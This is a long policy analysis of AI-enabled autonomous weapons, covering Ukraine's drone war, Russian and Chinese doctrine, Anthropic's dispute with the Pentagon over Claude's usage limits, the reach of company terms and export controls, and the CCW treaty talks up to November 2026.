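President Zelensky has promoted these weapons but also warned about them, telling the UN General Assembly in 2025 that the world urgently needed rules for AI in weapons. In autumn 2026 he warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the following year, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. "Lead" could mean either recommending decisions or making them. The defence ministry's AI centre wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from front-line units to the high command, which would leave people formally in charge, unlike a drone that selects its own targets. Ukraine could adopt such a system without allowing drones to select their own targets, although commanders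 who receive hundreds of recommendations a day may have little time to question them.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster system. He said that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but that disagreeing and being right changes nothing. This overstates the case, because an operator who correctly overrules the software can stop a strike on an ambulance. When they could check the evidence, the West Point cadets rejected wrong advice about 11 times in 12. Hoskins's argument is stronger where an operator has neither time nor evidence.

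He also thinks a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. This may be a good prediction, but it does not determine what Ukraine is permitted to do. Supporters of fewer limits often add that Russia is not holding back. The law of war still binds a state whose enemy breaks it, so Russian attacks on petrol stations do not entitle Ukraine to use a drone that cannot tell a fuel lorry from a bus. The ministry's rule on human verification, however, goes further than most governments think the law requires, so Ukraine could drop it and still fight lawfully, provided the weapons met the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

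### Russian and Chinese policy

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022. In papers submitted to talks in Geneva, Russia accepts that people should keep control of weapons and lists ways to do it, such as limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, and allowing an operator to intervene or switch the weapon off. But it holds that each state should choose its own methods and that existing law is sufficient.

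Much of what Russian forces do fits this policy. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press in April 2026 that operators of Russian drones still had to determine the target, which the drone could then pursue. The V2U and the new Molniya fit the policy less well. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia was limited to a certain area and type of target, but it had no antenna, so no one could intervene. Russia could reply that programming the route was its chosen method of control, but a policy that allows that drone does not restrict much. A civilian petrol station would also be an unlawful target under any method of control.

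China's official language is stricter, but it defines autonomous weapons very narrowly. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for human control of weapons and urged large countries not to seek absolute military advantage. In 2018 it had said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, most weapons that any army is likely to buy would escape the ban, including the Harpy. The Molniya cannot be recalled, but nothing suggests that it learns during a mission, so it would probably escape the ban too.

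Chinese practice is harder to judge, because the country has not fought a major war since 1979 and has published no equivalent of the American directive. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that warfare would become "intelligent", and its armed forces have invested heavily in drones and swarms. That year the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese companies of selling drones in the Middle East advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. Esper represented a rival government with an interest in making the accusation, and manufacturers often exaggerate what their products can do. Neither the accusation nor the advertisements show that anyone used the drones that way. But selling such drones would not conflict with China's stated policy, which concerned the use of these weapons and not their development.

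### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have also set limits. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and its model Claude ran on classified networks, partly through Palantir. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch describes as weapons that would select and attack targets with no human involvement. Claude was still used in Maven, where a person approves the targets.

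Hegseth's January memo called for AI contracts to permit any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that the safeguards such weapons would need did not yet exist. He said he did not object to the weapons on principle, thought they might prove critical to national defence, and offered to help the Pentagon with research to improve them.

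Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude this way. They objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces could do, when the law and the department's own policies already set limits. They also feared that a company could cut off a system during an operation. That fear had some basis, since SpaceX said in 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using its Starlink satellite service to control drones.

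If both sides meant what they said, the clause on weapons would have changed nothing at the time. The dispute was about who would decide later, when the models had improved or the policy had changed. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, distinguishes between who controls a system in use and what it may lawfully do (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He thinks Congress should set the limits. That seems right for what a system may lawfully do, since legislators don't have to vote on a company's terms or a department's directive. But until Congress acts, a manufacturer that thinks its product is unfit for a purpose has an ordinary reason not to sell it for that purpose.

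The government did much more than end the contract. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems, and told military contractors not to do business with it. Maven was still using Claude when the war against Iran began the next day.

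NSPM-11 turned part of the government's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without government approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. Horowitz questioned how the United States would benefit from losing one of the world's leading AI companies.

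Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Under her order, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not use the disagreement to cut the company off from other agencies or from contractors' unrelated business (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

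On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label in the other case, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Washington court does not hear appeals from Lin's court, so its ruling did not overturn hers. The label therefore stood under one law, although Lin had rejected the wider campaign against the company. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to select targets.

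Rival companies accepted the Pentagon's standard. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems a few days before the deadline Hegseth had set for Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the deadline. It also accepted all lawful purposes, but it published contract wording that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

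OpenAI's wording resembles Anthropic's limit, but its effect depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. OpenAI's other condition may be more restrictive. Its models would run only in data centres, so a drone that had lost its communications link could not use them.

### What company terms and export controls can reach

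A company can enforce its terms on a large language model because the model runs on many expensive chips in a data centre, and customers normally reach it through a network. The company can examine requests, refuse some of them and close accounts, although it may see much less on a classified network.

The recognition software on a drone works without any of this. A small vision model may consist of about five million numbers, which take up 10 megabytes at two bytes each, about as much as a few photographs. A language model with 500 billion numbers would take up a terabyte, 100,000 times as much. Developers can download a free vision model, train it further on their own labelled pictures and compress it. Several told Euromaidan Press that it would then fit on the kind of cheap single-board computer that hobbyists use. After that, it can run without an account, a connection or anyone's permission.

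A licence can still forbid military use, but an army at war has little reason to fear being sued for breach of contract. In 2024 it became known that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military intelligence work, even though Meta's terms banned military uses at the time. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not stop it. Limits on hardware sales have also been hard to enforce. The drone maker DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but both armies kept buying its Mavic drones through resellers.

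Large models would also be badly suited to steering a drone remotely. A jammed drone cannot reach a data centre, and a connected one flying at 60 km/h travels 17 metres while waiting one second for an answer. Anthropic's refusal therefore had little effect on the drones that attack targets on their own in Ukraine. It mattered more for targeting centres, which have network connections and time to wait for answers, and for future systems in which a language model might direct many drones at once.

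A company's terms can also affect work done before a flight, such as writing guidance software or labelling training pictures. But a request to label lorries in aerial photographs looks much the same whether the customer is counting traffic or training a weapon. To tell the two uses apart, the company would need other evidence, such as who owns the account or what else the customer has asked for.

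Export controls can block a physical object more easily than a download. But the Nvidia computers found in Russian drones were cheap and widely available from resellers. If controls raised the price of one from $300 to $900, a Molniya drone that now costs up to $1,600 would cost $600 more, and Russia would get fewer drones for its money. But equipping 1,000 drones would cost only $600,000 more, and the computers would fit in a small van.

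The data centres that train the largest models need thousands of chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and enough electricity to attract attention. Governments can track these data centres far more easily than the chips in drones. Controls on advanced chips are therefore more likely to slow a country's work on large models, including those that might plan a military campaign, than to keep recognition software off its drones.

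## Treaty talks in Geneva and New York, 2013–2026

Company terms and export controls barely affect the software on a small drone, and each government writes its own military rules. A treaty would set common limits for the states that joined it. Governments have discussed such a treaty since 2013, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In November 2026 a majority of governments wanted to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons, but they had to settle for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument that may not be binding.

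### From informal meetings to a draft text

In November 2013, seven months after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the members replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states.

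The members adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should review new weapons and consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. States could agree on the principles fairly easily because they do not ban any particular weapon or specify how much human control is enough.

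The members hold a review conference every five years, and the December 2021 conference was the first real chance to go further. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules. Two years later the members gave the expert group the more definite task of drafting "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in August 2024 and revised it as the talks went on, so diplomats called it the rolling text.

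In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 CCW members, or 55 percent of the membership.

### How consensus gives each state a veto

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of the 128 objects. The objector does not have to persuade anyone or offer an alternative. The rule also affects drafts long before a final decision, because a chair who expects an objection to a passage will usually soften or delete it.

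Members also need consensus on procedure. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules for the annual meeting unless the other members restricted observers such as campaign groups, so the meeting was held informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024). The 2025 meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

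A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so even without a veto Russia could avoid being bound by a rule it dislikes. The veto lets it stop other states from making the rule within the CCW. An opponent may want to do this because a protocol that most countries had joined would put political pressure on the rest.

The best argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries that make and use the weapons in the talks. In 1995 the members agreed a protocol banning blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and China, Russia and the United States all later joined it. But new protocols are rare. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW had made no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. That is true of restrictions on the use of a weapon, but in 2003 the members agreed a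 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by vote, and no state has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, and the full Assembly then adopted it by 152 to 4. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reprints the resulting report. The committee approved a second resolution in 2024 by 161 votes to 3, and the full Assembly then adopted it by 166 to 3. It led to two days of consultations in New York.

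In 2025 the committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation". The United States had supported the first two resolutions but opposed this one. Russia opposed all three. In 2026 support rose to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

More states vote for these resolutions than support a treaty, because a government can vote for a resolution that asks for a report or more talks without accepting any limit on its own weapons. A few weeks after 163 states backed the 2026 resolution, campaigners counted 98 in favour of a binding instrument.

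### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty propose banning only those autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or control. They would allow the rest, which could include a ship's Phalanx, but limit their targets, where and how long they operate, and require human supervision.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, shows what this might look like in practice. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", including those whose target types a person set beforehand. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. For the weapons it allows, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise that joins the Pentagon's preferred noun to the one campaigners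 use in "meaningful human control". States should achieve this by, among other things:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- keeping the weapon inside a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects;
- preventing it from significantly changing its own mission settings, including by learning during the mission;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

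The draft can be tried on weapons and missions from earlier in the drone war and the debate about it:

| Weapon or mission | Covered by the draft? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that steers itself to a lorry the pilot marked | No, because a person selected the lorry | Only existing law applies |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Allowed, within limits |
| 20-minute search of empty farmland for armoured vehicles | Yes | Allowed if tests show that its users can anticipate the effects |
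| Six-hour search of a town for lorries | Yes | Probably prohibited |
| The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia | Yes, if its software was to select the tank | Prohibited if the petrol station was civilian, as under existing law |

The draft introduces its restrictions with "should", which advises states without obliging them, and it gives no figures for area or time. Its last measure would allow a drone that nobody can recall, provided the drone disables itself at some point. Negotiators could tighten these restrictions in a treaty, but they would start from a text that even the states opposed to a treaty had helped to write.

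### The ICRC's ban on weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase comes from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

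The ICRC warns that such weapons could endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that they could spread to armed groups, to criminals, and to police forces, which are allowed to use force only when absolutely necessary.

A drone that hunts tanks would remain legal, even though it kills the crew, because its target profile is a vehicle. A tank is nearly always a lawful target, while a person on foot may be a civilian, so the distinction is less arbitrary than it may seem. A harder objection is that infantry in Ukraine move on foot in twos and threes, which gives an army that expects jamming a strong military reason to want a drone that can find them on its own. Negotiators would also have to settle borderline cases, such as a drone that searches for motorcycles or rifles.

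The ICRC also wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects that are lawful targets only while an army is using them, such as a borrowed bus. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained a similar restriction, but the chair's draft of July 2026 did not. The restriction would make a considerable difference in Ukraine, because a Hornet searching without an operator would not be allowed to attack a civilian-type lorry, even one full of ammunition.

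### The case for a treaty and the case for existing law

Supporters of a treaty worry first that these weapons will spread. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars, and anyone who has the software can copy it. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could discourage companies from selling finished weapons and governments from supplying them to allies.

Supporters' best argument is perhaps about speed. An army that waits for a person to approve each target may lose to one that doesn't, so each army has a reason to remove the person even if both would prefer to keep one. A shared limit could let both keep human approval, if each trusted the other to comply. Supporters also want clearer accountability. The December draft would have states investigate incidents internally and keep a responsible human chain of command, which might at least produce the records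 that investigators of the Zaporizhzhia strike lack.

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate added that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records these remarks and also shows the main opponents of a treaty explaining their positions.

Russia repeated that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. It saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions and argued, much as Ronald Arkin had, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The American delegate wanted more expert work on how existing rules apply and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United States largely prefers to leave controls to individual states, according to the Guardian's reporting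 in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). India warned against stigmatising a technology that is still changing and pointed out that countries face different threats.

In its strongest form, the argument against a treaty is that a new rule would either repeat the law of war, which adds nothing, or prohibit some attacks that are lawful today, perhaps including some that would have killed fewer civilians than artillery. Under such a prohibition, a state facing invasion would give up a lawful means of defence while its enemy might not.

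The first half of this dilemma is weaker than the second, because a new rule can clarify what an older one leaves unclear. The American delegate raised the open question of when and how states should review a weapon after modifying it. Ukrainian companies retrain their recognition models constantly, so the answer would determine how often an army has to repeat its legal review. The second half is a real drawback of any ban, and supporters have to argue that the risks of misuse and error outweigh it.

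The attack in Zaporizhzhia does little to support either side's argument. If Russia was already breaking existing law there, another prohibition might not have stopped it, but the strike also weakens the case for letting states choose their own methods of control.

### Whether states could define, check and obey a ban

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, suggests that autonomous weapons can be defined precisely enough for a treaty, although this is difficult and critics often say it is impossible. The 2008 treaty exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten small bombs if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy and deactivate itself. The negotiators turned a concern about indiscriminate harm into features that an inspector can count or weigh. They exempted some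 munitions that find their own targets because these leave fewer unexploded bombs behind.

Autonomy has fewer features of this kind. The same Hornet can attack with or without an operator's approval, and the difference may be one setting. A treaty could require physical equipment, such as a recorder that stores each target and approval, but a rule about what the software does would be much harder to check.

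If an army installed prohibited software on 1,000 of its 100,000 drones, inspectors who examined 300 drones at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one with the prohibited software. But soldiers could restore the permitted version before the inspectors arrived and reinstall the prohibited one in minutes after they left. Inspectors could compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of an approved version, but a match would show only what was on the drone that day. Few armies would let foreigners examine their targeting software anyway.

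Wreckage can help show whether a person approved the target, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia. A crashed Hornet might reveal much less, because it has a radio link whether or not anyone used it to do so.

The landmine treaty shows that a ban can have effects without routine inspections. Its members report on their own stockpiles each year and can question one another, and independent researchers look for violations. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Deleting a program is less final than destroying a mine, because a government can keep a copy on a memory stick.

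The landmine treaty has a worse record in war. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Russia has laid mines across much of occupied Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave because of the threat from Russia, and Ukraine announced it was suspending its membership. Lithuania also left the cluster-munition treaty that year. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had not joined that treaty, and in 2023 the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells.

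Governments that gave up mines in the 1990s generally thought they could fight without them. Many armies now expect to depend on autonomous drones, so a treaty on them would face the same pressure sooner. It would probably affect what countries buy and sell in peacetime more than what armies do in a desperate war.

### The September 2026 report

The expert group finished its work in Geneva on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. All the CCW's members accepted the group's report, which describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and lists measures for testing, training and accountability. Agreement on the description was an achievement, because China had once proposed a far narrower one and the group had long been unable to agree on one, as the American delegate said.

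Compromise weakened the text. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for several late changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Brazil complained that it also left out the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That prohibition was the core of the first tier. Existing law still prohibits such attacks, but including the prohibition in the report would have tied the rule explicitly to autonomous weapons.

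When a group drafts by consensus, a dispute over one word can remove a whole paragraph. The December draft stated that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told the group on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he removed the paragraph.

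The report left the next step to the review conference in November. Human Rights Watch considered the text a good enough basis for negotiations despite its gaps. On 22 October, Ireland, France, Germany, Brazil and 46 other states asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. The Irish-led group proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, nearly as many days as the experts had met in three years.

### The night of 20–21 November

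The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with another procedural dispute, over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign had counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

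*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes changes to a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority had backed. By Thursday evening, delegations had put its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the proposal became a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law, and diplomats were unsure what that meant.

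After midnight the supporters gave up the word "protocol", and then the commitment to a binding result. At about 2 a.m. the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 both phrases were gone. Shortly before 5 a.m. the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Guardian reported the same wording, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the deadline as 2028.

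Delegates said informally that Russia's representatives had no instructions allowing them to accept any negotiations. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with the drafts. Løvold, who favours a treaty, also blames the United States. The published accounts support him better for the week as a whole, when American diplomats opposed a specific mandate, than for the last hours, when the reported objections were Russian.

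Switzerland's foreign ministry described the same result as a significant step forward, in a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had a reason to be positive. The successive mandates give its view some support:

| Year | What the CCW's members agreed to do |
|---|---|
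| 2013 | "Discuss the questions" that autonomous weapons raise |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The object of the mandate has become more definite, moving from questions to measures to an instrument. But an instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, and the verb is the same one states used in 2021. Any member can also veto the finished text or its adoption as a binding protocol. The new wording is arguably progress on paper, but it took 13 years and still commits no state to a rule.

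### Routes outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by vote. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a UN conference, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

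A group of willing governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did on landmines and Norway and its partners did on cluster munitions, in both cases after disappointing CCW talks. Ninety-four states signed the cluster-munition treaty on the day it opened, so the 98 that wanted a binding instrument in November would be enough for a similar start. But they may not all join. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the CCW. Russia, India and South Korea also opposed separate forums.

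Panama suggested a third possibility, Article 8 of the CCW itself. A majority of members can use it to call a conference on a new protocol. But under the article, states adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so a single state might still be able to block the protocol at the conference.

The main objection to going ahead without the major powers, as Singapore's delegate stated it, is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The landmine treaty is a partial answer, since it changed production and trade even though the major powers did not join. Allies of the United States would have a more practical problem, because they train and fight alongside American forces that could still use the weapons. The cluster-munition treaty dealt with this by letting its members join operations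 with countries outside it, while forbidding them to use the munitions themselves or to request their use when the choice of munitions was theirs alone.
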